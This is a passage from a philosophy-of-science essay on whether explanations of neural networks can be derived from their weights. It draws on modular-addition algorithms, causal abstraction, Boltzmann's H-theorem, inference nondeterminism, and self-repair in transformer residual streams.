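Sober replies that a derivation can explain even if it lists many alternatives joined by "or". If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, finding out which chemicals do the damage still helps explain why smokers get cancer. He gives a similar reply to Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that fits through a square hole but not a round one. Putnam thought that the shapes explain this and that a description of every particle doesn't. Sober thinks the particle description explains too much but still explains, since the particles, unlike the peg's colour, are relevant to whether it fits. Putnam also preferred the explanation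 by shape because it is more general, and Sober answers that scientists look for laws about the particles as well.

I think Sober is right about this, at least for networks, where a derivation doesn't need laws. The counting network and the comparing network both output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is on. We can prove this for each network separately and conclude that any network with either set of weights will do the same. This explanation is perfectly good, though not very illuminating.

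The list of weights is infinite, because we can double the weights into unit A and halve the weight out of it without changing any output, and any other positive factor works as well as two. But one line of algebra covers all these networks, since ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for every positive c. A long "or" is a serious problem only when we have no argument that covers many cases together.

### The clock and the pizza

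The best-known task for which more than one realisation has been reported is modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic from the first section. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this arithmetic with 59 numbers instead of a clock's twelve, and concluded that the networks had learned at least two different algorithms.

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The Clock algorithm adds angles. With twelve hours, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which add up to 390°, or 30°, so the answer is 1. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is on the same line through the centre as the midpoint of 0 and 1, and every other pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on that line too. So the line gives the answer, except when the numbers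 are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the circle, but a different sum.

The algorithms therefore give different scores to a possible answer c when the inputs are a and b:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Because of the extra factor, a Pizza network should score its answer above the others by a smaller margin when a and b are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. When they isolated one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. A transformer with ordinary attention didn't show the pattern, and they classed it as a Clock.

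Later work casts doubt on the contrast. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It is related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They downloaded one of the original Clock networks and found that its activations formed the same disc as those of a Pizza network.

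Part of their argument is a derivation. Before ReLU, a typical neuron in the first layer computes roughly cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ), where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and ψ are shifts that the network learned. If the shifts are equal, this becomes

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

The inputs now appear only in the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. So every such neuron depends on the inputs only through the Pizza's midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found empirically that the shifts were nearly always equal, or close to equal, in hundreds of trained networks with both kinds of attention.

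If this is right, an "or" that seemed to have two members had only one. But neurons match the cosine formula only approximately, and a network that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their positions on the circle, learned a different shape, a torus, though the disc is a flattened version of it. So the number of realisations depends partly on how abstractly we describe them.

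### Linking a whole algorithm

We can say that a network uses a particular algorithm only if we have a bridge principle for every step and the steps affect each other in the network as they do in the algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of when the second condition holds.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with two pairs of symbols, where each symbol is 0 or 1. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a network they built by hand, the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) handle the first pair, as in the comparing network. The bridge principle is that the first pair matches if and only if these two units have equal values.

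We can test this with an interchange intervention. We run the network on an input where both pairs match, but give the two units their values from an input where the first pair doesn't match. In the algorithm, changing the result of the first check changes the answer from "yes" to "no", so the network's answer should change too. If the network and the algorithm agree for every such swap at every step, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. If they don't always agree, researchers report the share of swaps on which they do, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

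Trained networks are rarely this tidy, and a step may not correspond to any particular group of units. Researchers therefore look for new axes in the space of activations. The usual method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a rotation of the axes to maximize the accuracy.

### Too many explanations

A single unit often fits more than one bridge principle. In the counting network, unit A can be 0, 1 or 2. We could read it as "at least one input is on" by using a threshold of 0.5, or as "both inputs are on" by using a threshold of 1.5. Only the first reading works in an explanation of the whole network, because unit B already means "both inputs are on", and two units with that meaning wouldn't tell us whether one input is on or none.

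Larger networks usually have many survivors. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the counting network's task. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they listed the ways to read its units as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that fit the activations. They found about 536 readings per subnetwork, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. This search found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

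Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

The 85 subnetworks are less of a problem for a derivation than they seem, because each shows that part of the network could do the job alone, whereas a derivation from all the weights includes every unit and gives its exact contribution. The same applies to a result Yavuz found in larger models. He used riddles, such as one whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and for each found twelve neurons that could push the model towards a related wrong answer, such as Simba. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. Among the riddles where all twelve together worked, he found two subsets with no neuron in common that each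 worked alone for 3 of 10 riddles in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. In such cases, saying that particular neurons are responsible is a poor explanation, but the weights still determine what every neuron adds.

The 536 readings are a bigger problem, because a derivation about features needs a reading, and the weights alone don't determine one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if each lets us predict and control the network. That works as long as the explanations give the same predictions for the inputs we care about. But explanations can give the same predictions for every input of 0s and 1s and different predictions for other inputs, as "counts" and "compares" do.

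### Mappings that fit anything

Every reading so far has used a threshold. If we allow more complicated readings, we can read almost anything into a network. For example, unit A is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 or 2 otherwise, so we could adopt the principle that exactly one input is on if and only if A is neither 0 nor 2. On this reading, A is enough to solve the task and B is unnecessary. We can show that this is wrong by intervening. If we force A to 1 when both inputs are on, the output is 1 − 2 = −1, but on this reading it should be 1.

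Sutter and colleagues proved that interventions can't expose such mistakes if the mapping is flexible enough. On their assumptions, *any* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *any* network that performs it. They assume that we could list the possible inputs one by one, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. (They restrict the swaps to values that some input could produce, as researchers do in practice.)

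Something like this should be true because a mapping can carry out the algorithm in place of the network. If no two inputs produce the same activations, the mapping can in effect identify the input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select replacement activations that lead to the required output.

Their experiments suggest that this problem also occurs in practice. They tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, they matched an algorithm for this task to the models almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

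### Restricting the bridge principles

In their defence of Nagel, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann required that the old law should not follow from the added assumptions alone. A similar test would help here. If the same kind of mapping fits a network with random weights just as well, the trained weights contribute nothing to the explanation, which is the case with the flexible mappings.

The most common proposal is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, and the city principle is of this kind. Linear mappings do much better on the test. In the experiment with names, they came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the mappings also can't magnify the activations.

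Some networks don't store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that were trained to repeat sequences and that encode a symbol's position in the *size* of a vector, so no single direction corresponds to the position. We will miss this if we allow only linear mappings, but allowing others means we need another way to rule out the mappings that fit everything. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and don't claim to have solved it.

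Another proposal is to fix the bridge principle on some inputs and test it on very different ones. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible mapping did badly on sentences with names it hadn't been trained on. Geiger and colleagues think an explanation of a network should generalise to such unfamiliar inputs, since we can observe only a small sample of the network's behaviour. They also point out that even a contrived mapping shows how to control the network, so the theorem is not entirely bad news. They seem right about control, but a mapping that works only on the inputs used to build it can't support a derivation about any others.

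Linear mappings can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and connecting it to nothing. The neuron is −3 for "the man next to the counter" and 3 for "the woman next to the counter". Another direction controls the verb, giving "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive, and it is −1 for both sentences. Replacing the man's projection on a line at 45° to the two directions with the woman's would move the activations for the man's sentence from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), changing the verb from "is" to "are". The model would then appear to use the subject's gender to decide between singular and plural.

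Deriving the verb from the weights would avoid this mistake, because the weights out of the added neuron are all zero. This is harder in real models, where few directions are completely disconnected from the output. The same researchers used linear mappings and found spurious features of this kind in trained models on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

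## Finding the assumptions a derivation leaves unstated

People who add a bridge principle to a derivation usually know they are adding a premise. Other premises go unstated and unnoticed because the steps that depend on them look like plain calculation. A derivation with a hidden premise doesn't prove what it seems to prove.

We can look for hidden assumptions by checking a derivation one step at a time. For each step, we try to describe a case in which all the premises so far are true but the step's result is false. If we find one, we write down whatever rules it out as a new premise and check the step again. For example, the gas-law derivation needed a premise about the directions in which molecules move, because Newton's laws also allow them all to move along parallel lines.

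Adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion" would make any derivation valid, but we would learn nothing from it. A useful new premise is about whatever made the step fail, and we can check it without first checking the conclusion.

### How Boltzmann derived one-way change

Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones and not back again. Physicists describe this with a quantity called entropy, which never falls in an isolated system. Newton's mechanics has no such one-way rule. If we film colliding molecules and play the film backwards, the motion still obeys Newton's laws. In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann nevertheless claimed to have derived the one-way growth of entropy from the motion of molecules.

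Let f(v) be the share of a gas's molecules that have velocity v. Boltzmann defined a quantity H by adding up f(v) × ln f(v) over all velocities. H is large when most of the molecules have similar velocities and small when their velocities are spread out, so minus H behaves like entropy. He then derived the Boltzmann equation, which describes how collisions change f, and used it to prove that H never rises. This result is called the H-theorem.

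To work out how collisions change f, Boltzmann had to count them. He took the number of pairs with velocities v₁ and v₂ that are about to collide to be proportional to

f(v₁) × f(v₂)

This is correct only if the two velocities are uncorrelated. Similarly, in a town where half the people are men and a tenth of the people play chess, men who play chess make up a twentieth of the population only if men and women are equally likely to play.

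According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), Boltzmann called his formula "so simple that one might almost say it is self-evident" and moved on. The article lists several premises he didn't state. There must be enough molecules for f to be a smooth curve, they must collide only two at a time, and all the assumptions must remain true as the gas changes.

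### Loschmidt's objection

Josef Loschmidt raised the problem in 1876. He imagined a container in which one atom is moving and all the others lie still on the bottom. Collisions gradually share out the motion, and H falls. If every velocity were then reversed, the collisions would happen again backwards until one atom was moving and the rest lay still, and H would rise. Since both motions obey the laws of mechanics, the H-theorem can't follow from those laws alone.

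Loschmidt's objection shows that a premise is missing, but not which one. A simple model that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest published in 1912 makes it easier to find. Brown and Myrvold (2008) use this model to analyse the objection in *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics*. Square "trees" are scattered at random on a plain, and molecules of "wind" blow between them. The molecules all have the same speed, pass through one another, and move only right, up, left or down. The sides of the trees are at 45 degrees to these directions, so a molecule that hits a tree makes a right-angled turn.

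The counterpart of Boltzmann's assumption is that the same fraction of every group hits a tree in each short interval. Suppose that 10 per cent of each group turns one way and 10 per cent the other, and that no molecule hits two trees in one interval. If 1,000 molecules start out moving right, the assumption gives these numbers, with H now calculated from the number moving in each direction:

| | Right | Up | Left | Down | H |
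|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,908 |
| After one interval | 800 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 6,269 |
| After two intervals | 660 | 160 | 20 | 160 | 5,969 |

If we reverse every velocity at the end of the first interval, 800 molecules are moving left, 100 up and 100 down, and H is still 6,269. In the next interval, the 800 go back over ground they have just crossed without hitting anything, so none of them hits a tree. The other 200 head straight back to the trees they have just bounced off, so all of them do. All 1,000 end up moving left, and H goes back up to 6,908. If 20 per cent of each group had hit a tree, H would have fallen to 5,969 as before.

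The reversed molecules obey every rule of the model except the assumption about collisions, and the same is true in a gas. Two molecules that have just collided have related velocities, because the collision produced both. After a reversal, those two molecules are about to collide and their velocities are still related, so multiplying f(v₁) by f(v₂) gives the wrong number of collisions.

This also shows why the assumption doesn't follow from mechanics. Anything that follows from the laws of mechanics alone is true of every motion they allow, including the reversed motion, but the assumption is false of the reversed motion. We could just as well assume that molecules are uncorrelated immediately *after* they collide, and the same reasoning would then prove that entropy never grows.

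Boltzmann first replied, in 1877, that states like the reversed one are so improbable that we can ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unsatisfactory, because any reasonable way of assigning probabilities gives a state and its reversal the same probability. If we ignore the reversed gas for being improbable, we also have to ignore the original gas, whose entropy we wanted to explain. S. H. Burbury and G. H. Bryan did not trace the problem to the assumption about collisions until 1894, after someone wrote to *Nature* to ask what exactly the H-theorem proves.

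### Stating the collision assumption properly

Boltzmann needed his assumption to hold at every moment, but modern derivations need it only at the start. Oscar Lanford proved the first major result of this kind in 1975, for molecules that behave like tiny hard balls, but his proof covered only a small fraction of the average time between a molecule's collisions. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, put that average at around a billionth of a second for a gas at room temperature and atmospheric pressure. Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, extended the proof to any length of time for which the equation has a solution.

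We can now write out the main premises:

- The molecules are hard spheres that obey Newton's laws.
- At the start, their positions and velocities are independent of one another, except that no two spheres overlap.
- The number of spheres grows without limit while their diameter shrinks, at a rate that keeps the average time between collisions roughly the same.
- The Boltzmann equation has a smooth solution for the period in question.

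The conclusion is that, as the number of spheres grows, the share of them in any given range of positions and velocities becomes almost certain to be very close to the equation's prediction. Collisions still create correlations, but in a gas this thin, two spheres that are already correlated almost never collide with each other.

This is a big improvement on the 1872 derivation, but it doesn't explain why the second premise should be true of any actual gas. Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, call this a major open problem. One textbook defends the premise by pointing out that experiments usually begin with a gas in equilibrium, where the molecules are independent. Dekkers and Landsman answer that all the interesting starting states are out of equilibrium. This seems decisive, because a gas in equilibrium has no entropy growth to explain.

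They also point out that the premise has no direction in time. If the molecules are independent at noon, we can run the derivation backwards from noon as well as forwards, and it gives higher entropy both before and after. We get one-way growth only by assuming independence at the beginning of the process and asking about what comes later. So anyone who uses the theorem to explain why entropy grows also needs a reason for assuming independence at the beginning.

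### Hull's objection about cells

In the 1970s the philosopher David Hull argued that attempts to derive heredity from molecules leave out many premises. What a molecule does depends on the cell around it, so a derivation also has to describe the cell.

Schaffner's account of dominance is a good test. It concerns two versions of a gene, a and b, with DNA sequences α and β. According to Schaffner, a is dominant over b if and only if three things are true:

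- Two copies of α produce a protein that leads to trait A.
- Two copies of β produce a different protein, which leads to trait B.
- One copy of each produces the first protein, and so trait A.

The three molecular facts imply that a is dominant, but a second gene can change the outcome, as it does in Labradors. One version of a pigment gene gives them black fur and another gives them brown. Black is dominant, so a dog with one copy of each should be black, but some of these dogs are yellow because they have no working copy of a second gene, which controls whether dark pigment gets into the fur.

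We therefore need the premise that the dog has a working copy of the second gene. We also need the premise that pigment cells reached its skin when it was an embryo, because fur stays white wherever they don't. It is hard to see where the list of premises will end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the same molecular pathway can have different functions in different parts of one animal, and that one gene can code for different products in different cells.

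Experimenters can easily miss such premises. A breeder whose dogs all had a working copy of the second gene would have no reason to suspect that it mattered. The philosopher Jason Robert makes a similar point about developmental genetics. Researchers change a gene while holding the rest of the organism fixed, so they learn what the gene does against that background but not what the background contributes.

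Nagel and Schaffner's answer to Hull was to add the context to the premises as initial conditions. This is logically fine, since Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of the thermometer also needed initial conditions, and we have just added two for the Labrador. But a deduction needs *every* condition that makes a difference, and for it to be a reduction to molecular biology, those conditions must be stated in molecular terms.

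A derivation that includes the condition "in a normal cell" still needs a molecular definition of "normal". If we define a normal cell as one in which the two versions of the gene have their usual effects, we have assumed the dominance that we wanted to derive.

Defenders of theory reduction respond here that reduction is possible in principle, because the total molecular state of an organism and its surroundings fixes its traits. Wimsatt complained that philosophers who concentrate on what is possible in principle misunderstand what is at issue when scientists argue about reduction. Schaffner himself accepted that reduction in his sense was peripheral to the practice of molecular biology. Hüttemann and Love describe such in-principle claims as claims about what we could say with a completed science.

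Nobody can check a derivation for hidden assumptions until somebody has written it down, which is another reason to side with Wimsatt here. Burbury and Bryan could find the mistake in Boltzmann's argument because Boltzmann had published all the steps. If someone says only that a derivation exists in principle, there are no steps to check.

### What the weights leave out

A network looks like a much better case for derivation than a dog, because we have its weights, its input and its rules. But "the rules" and "the input" cover more than they seem to. These are the main premises that we can't get from the weights:

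| Premise | What can go wrong without it | Can we state it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Which symbol each number stands for | The same output number could stand for "yes" or "no" | Yes, as a list |
| What the symbols mean | "Bath" could be a city or a tub | No |
| How the software chooses an output | The same scores can lead to different words | Yes, as a formula |
| Numerical precision and the order of additions | Rounding can reverse a close choice | Yes, with full control of the computer |
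| The surrounding software | Hidden instructions can change the input | Yes, for someone who can read it |
| Which inputs are possible | An input that nobody considered can be an exception | Yes, as a set |
| How often each input occurs | An average or an accuracy figure can be wrong | Only for artificial tasks |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. A language model receives and produces numbers, and a separate file lists which token (a word or part of a word) each number stands for. We can copy that file into the premises, but we also need bridge principles, like the one about cities, to state what the tokens mean.

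The surrounding software matters because a company that runs a chatbot usually adds its own instructions before the user's message, so the same weights can produce a refusal in one app and a helpful answer in another. An engineer at the company can include those instructions in the derivation's premises, but a user who has never seen them can't.

The model outputs a score for each possible next token, and other software chooses one. Usually the software chooses each token with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and they score 2 and 1, the first has a 73 per cent chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88 per cent chance at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer.

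### A thousand answers at temperature zero

In practice, a large language model run at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same request. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

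The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The answer about Feynman depended on how busy the server was with other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and its software splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. Many engineers instead blamed the graphics chip, which does many calculations at once, and thought that it added up the results in whatever order they finished. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because repeating one multiplication of large tables of numbers on such a chip gives exactly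 the same result every time.

The researchers then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, even after some optimisation, compared with 26 seconds before.

Like batch size, the number of chips and the chip version can change the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worse for models that reason at length before answering, since a tiny difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

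The other requests on the server resemble Hull's cellular context because they affect the result and nobody could discover them by studying the weights. But engineers listed the operations that depended on batch size and removed the dependence, which no biologist can do for a cell.

We can often derive which token the software will choose without knowing the order of the additions. Suppose we can show that rounding never changes a score by more than 0.01. If exact arithmetic puts the best token more than 0.02 ahead of the next, the software will choose it whatever the order. The top scores for the 103rd token of the Feynman answer must have been closer than that, because the runs chose different tokens there after identical text. With such a bound, we can derive the clear choices and identify the ones that might depend on the order.

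### Inputs that nobody has listed

Premises about inputs are harder to find. The counting network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the inputs are never both on in our data, unit B is always 0 on that data. We could then derive that the network detects whether either input is on and that B does nothing, and we would be right about every input we had. But the derivation assumes that the inputs are never both on, which isn't in the weights. If both do come on, B becomes 1 and the network outputs 0.

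Testing may not reveal the problem. If both inputs are on once in every thousand cases, our interpretation is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a random sample of 100 cases has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no exception.

The flexible mapping that Sutter and colleagues fitted to sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi had the same weakness, since it did well on familiar names and badly on new ones. Using it to explain how language models handle names in general would have required the false premise that new names behave like the old ones. More tests with the old names could not have shown that this premise was false, just as the breeder could have mated black and brown dogs for years without learning about the second gene.

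The possible inputs to a language model are easy to specify, since they are all the sequences of tokens up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them. A proof that covers every sequence needs no premise about which ones people use, but it has to cover a vast amount of gibberish, and a claim that is true of all ordinary text may be false of some gibberish.

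How often each input occurs is much harder to state, except in artificial tasks. Modular addition with 59 numbers has 3,481 possible input pairs, and we can stipulate that they are all equally likely. But nobody can write down the probability of every message that people will send to a chatbot next year. Researchers use samples of text instead, so they have to assume that future messages will be like the sample. To make estimates from weights, they often also have to assume that certain activations are independent of one another, which is the same kind of assumption that Boltzmann made about molecules.

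## Checking for constraints on the parts taken together

Boltzmann assumed that molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities. No single molecule can satisfy or break that assumption, because it is about how the velocities of different molecules are related. Such premises have no standard name, but we can call them "collective constraints". They are conditions on the parts taken together, such as a fixed total, and not facts about any one part. A derivation can describe every part correctly and still go wrong by omitting a collective constraint.

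Suppose three particles share three units of energy, and each has a whole number of units. One particle can have all three units (3 ways), one can have two and another one (6 ways), or each can have one (1 way), so there are 10 arrangements. If all 10 are equally likely, we can find the probabilities for the first particle by counting the ways in which the other two can share the rest:

| First particle's energy | Ways to share the rest | Probability |
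|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first particle is more likely to have a low energy because that leaves more for the other two, which can share a larger amount in more ways. Nothing about the first particle itself makes low energies more likely. If we drop the fixed total and let each particle have 0, 1, 2 or 3 units independently with equal chances, every probability becomes 0.25. If the same three particles share only two units, the chance that the first has none rises to 0.5. With a very large number of particles and an average of one unit each, every extra unit halves the probability. Nagel's statistical assumption about gases included the total energy for the same reason.

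We can look for a constraint like this by imagining that one part changes and asking whether everything else could stay the same. Here it couldn't, because giving the first particle another unit means taking one from the others.

### Wimsatt's four conditions

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, offers a more systematic test. He asks when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and calls a property of the whole aggregative if it meets four conditions:

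- **Swapping.** The property stays the same when we rearrange the parts or exchange them for equivalent ones.
- **Changing the number.** Adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property, not its kind.
- **Regrouping.** The property stays the same when we take the system apart and put it back together in different groups.
- **No cooperation or inhibition.** The parts don't strengthen or weaken one another's contributions.

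Mass meets all four conditions. A pile of bricks weighs the same however we stack or group them, and each brick adds its own mass regardless of the others. Of the examples Wimsatt tabulates, he counts only mass as truly aggregative. Physicists would now qualify even that, because a helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately, since binding them releases energy. Volume fails more obviously, as salt and water take up less room once the salt has dissolved.

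Amplifiers in series also seem to pass. If three amplifiers multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, together they multiply it by 30, in any order and however we group them. Adding a fourth changes only how much the signal is amplified. Wimsatt accepts this case, though multiplying may look like cooperation, because engineers measure amplification in decibels, and on that scale each amplifier adds a fixed amount.

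This works only because the amplifiers are in series, which Wimsatt calls an "implicit organizational constraint". If we instead send the signal through the first two side by side, add their outputs, and feed the sum to the third, the total amplification is (2 + 3) × 5 = 25. Swapping the first and third changes it to (5 + 3) × 2 = 16. Even in series, the order of real amplifiers can matter, because each has a maximum output. If the doubling amplifier can't output more than 10 volts, a 3-volt signal comes out at 30 volts when it goes through that amplifier before the fivefold one, but at 10 volts in the opposite order.

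Wimsatt concludes that apparent aggregativity usually comes from assumptions that nobody has examined.

### A sum whose terms depend on each other

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the attention units within a layer, called heads, work independently of each other and add their outputs. So the final list is a sum, with one term for the starting values and one for each head and each layer of neurons. For a given input, we can add these terms in any order or grouping.

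Removing one layer can change what another layer adds. Suppose the stream is a single number, s, which starts at 1. The first layer adds 2, making it 3. The second layer adds ReLU(4 − s)/2, which is 0.5, so the total is 3.5. If we remove the first layer, the second receives 1 instead of 3 and adds 1.5 instead of 0.5. The total is then 2.5, rather than the 1.5 we would get by subtracting the first layer's contribution from 3.5.

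*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point against researchers who treat the stream's additive form as a reason to trust their methods. Adding something to the stream changes what every later layer adds in complicated ways. The note also points out that any layered network is a sum in the same sense, if we multiply the output of every layer but the last by zero.

Wimsatt gives a similar warning about two formulas that Richard Levins proposed for an organism's fitness in a mixture of environments. One adds the fitnesses, weighted by how common each environment is, and the other multiplies them, using the same weights as exponents. Both look aggregative, but they rest on different assumptions about how the organism experiences its environments, and those assumptions don't appear in either formula. If fitness is 1 in half of the environments and 0.25 in the rest, the first formula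 gives 0.625 and the second gives 0.5.

### Fixed totals in attention and normalisation

An attention head gives each position a score and converts the scores into shares, which determine how much it draws on each position. Each share is proportional to e^score, and the shares add up to 1. Researchers usually call them "attention weights", but they are activations, because they depend on the input. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If we remove the first position, the other two shares become 0.731 and 0.269, so the second position's share nearly triples even though its score is still 1.

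Attention therefore fails Wimsatt's fourth condition, because a high score for one position reduces the shares of all the others. Whether a head draws heavily on the second position depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. The ratio between two shares, however, depends only on the difference between their two scores, so the second share is 2.72 times the third both before and after the removal.

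Normalisation also fixes a total. Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it. In the simplest version, they divide every number by the same amount so that the squares average 1. The list (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13). If we set the 3 to zero before rescaling, the result is (0, 1.41), so the second number is a quarter larger even though we changed only the first.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect in real models. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded the score of the correct next token. For many heads in the later layers, the score fell by less than the head had directly contributed. They estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of the difference. Removing a head usually makes the numbers in the stream smaller overall, so normalisation scales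 up what is left.

### Features that share dimensions

If two features have directions at right angles, turning one on doesn't change the projection on the other. A list of d numbers has room for only d directions that are all at right angles to each other. Researchers think that networks represent many more than d features by using directions that overlap slightly, which they call superposition. One reason to expect superposition is that so many neurons write to the stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a typical 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

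For example, with three features in two dimensions, the best we can do is to put their directions 120° apart. If only one feature is on, with strength 1, the projection on its own direction is 1 and the projections on the other two are −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so we can read off all three features correctly. If two features are on together, each with strength 1, each of their projections is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the true strength.

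No choice of directions avoids the overlap. For n directions in d dimensions, with n at least as large as d, the average squared overlap between different directions can't be less than

(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

With three directions in two dimensions this is 0.25, which is the square of −0.5. With a million directions in 10,000 dimensions it is about 0.0001, so a typical overlap can be as small as about 0.01. Each such overlap is harmless, but thousands of features that are on at once could add up to a large error. A derivation that reads features from a crowded stream therefore needs a premise about how many of them occur together, which we can't get by studying the features one at a time.

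### Compensation for removed parts

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a language model with 7 billion weights while it was recalling facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more, which partly compensated for the loss. Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation in many models, but it varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation.

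A later part can compensate for damage without detecting it, despite what the word "compensation" suggests. In the toy stream with two layers, the second layer adds 2 − s/2 for any s up to 4, whether or not the first layer is present. It adds more after the first layer is removed only because s is smaller.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that many parts of real models behave in this way. ("Ablation" is the usual word for removing a part.) They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of just removing this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed to the answer, and compared the results with a straight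 line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" and γ are fixed numbers for each part, though "own" can differ between true and false statements. If a part were a backup that switched on only when the signal became very weak, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise as the signal weakened. A straight line fitted much better than that shape. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 parts, and negative for 52 of those 68, so those 52 pushed harder towards the right answer as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of the part's range.

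The weights partly predict these slopes. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the direction the main neurons write to matches the direction each later part reads from. Parts with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But this calculation gives neither the sign of a slope nor its exact size, and the experiments covered only one task with a one-word answer. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation in these experiments. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 per cent, because removing a head shrinks the stream and reversing a signal need not.

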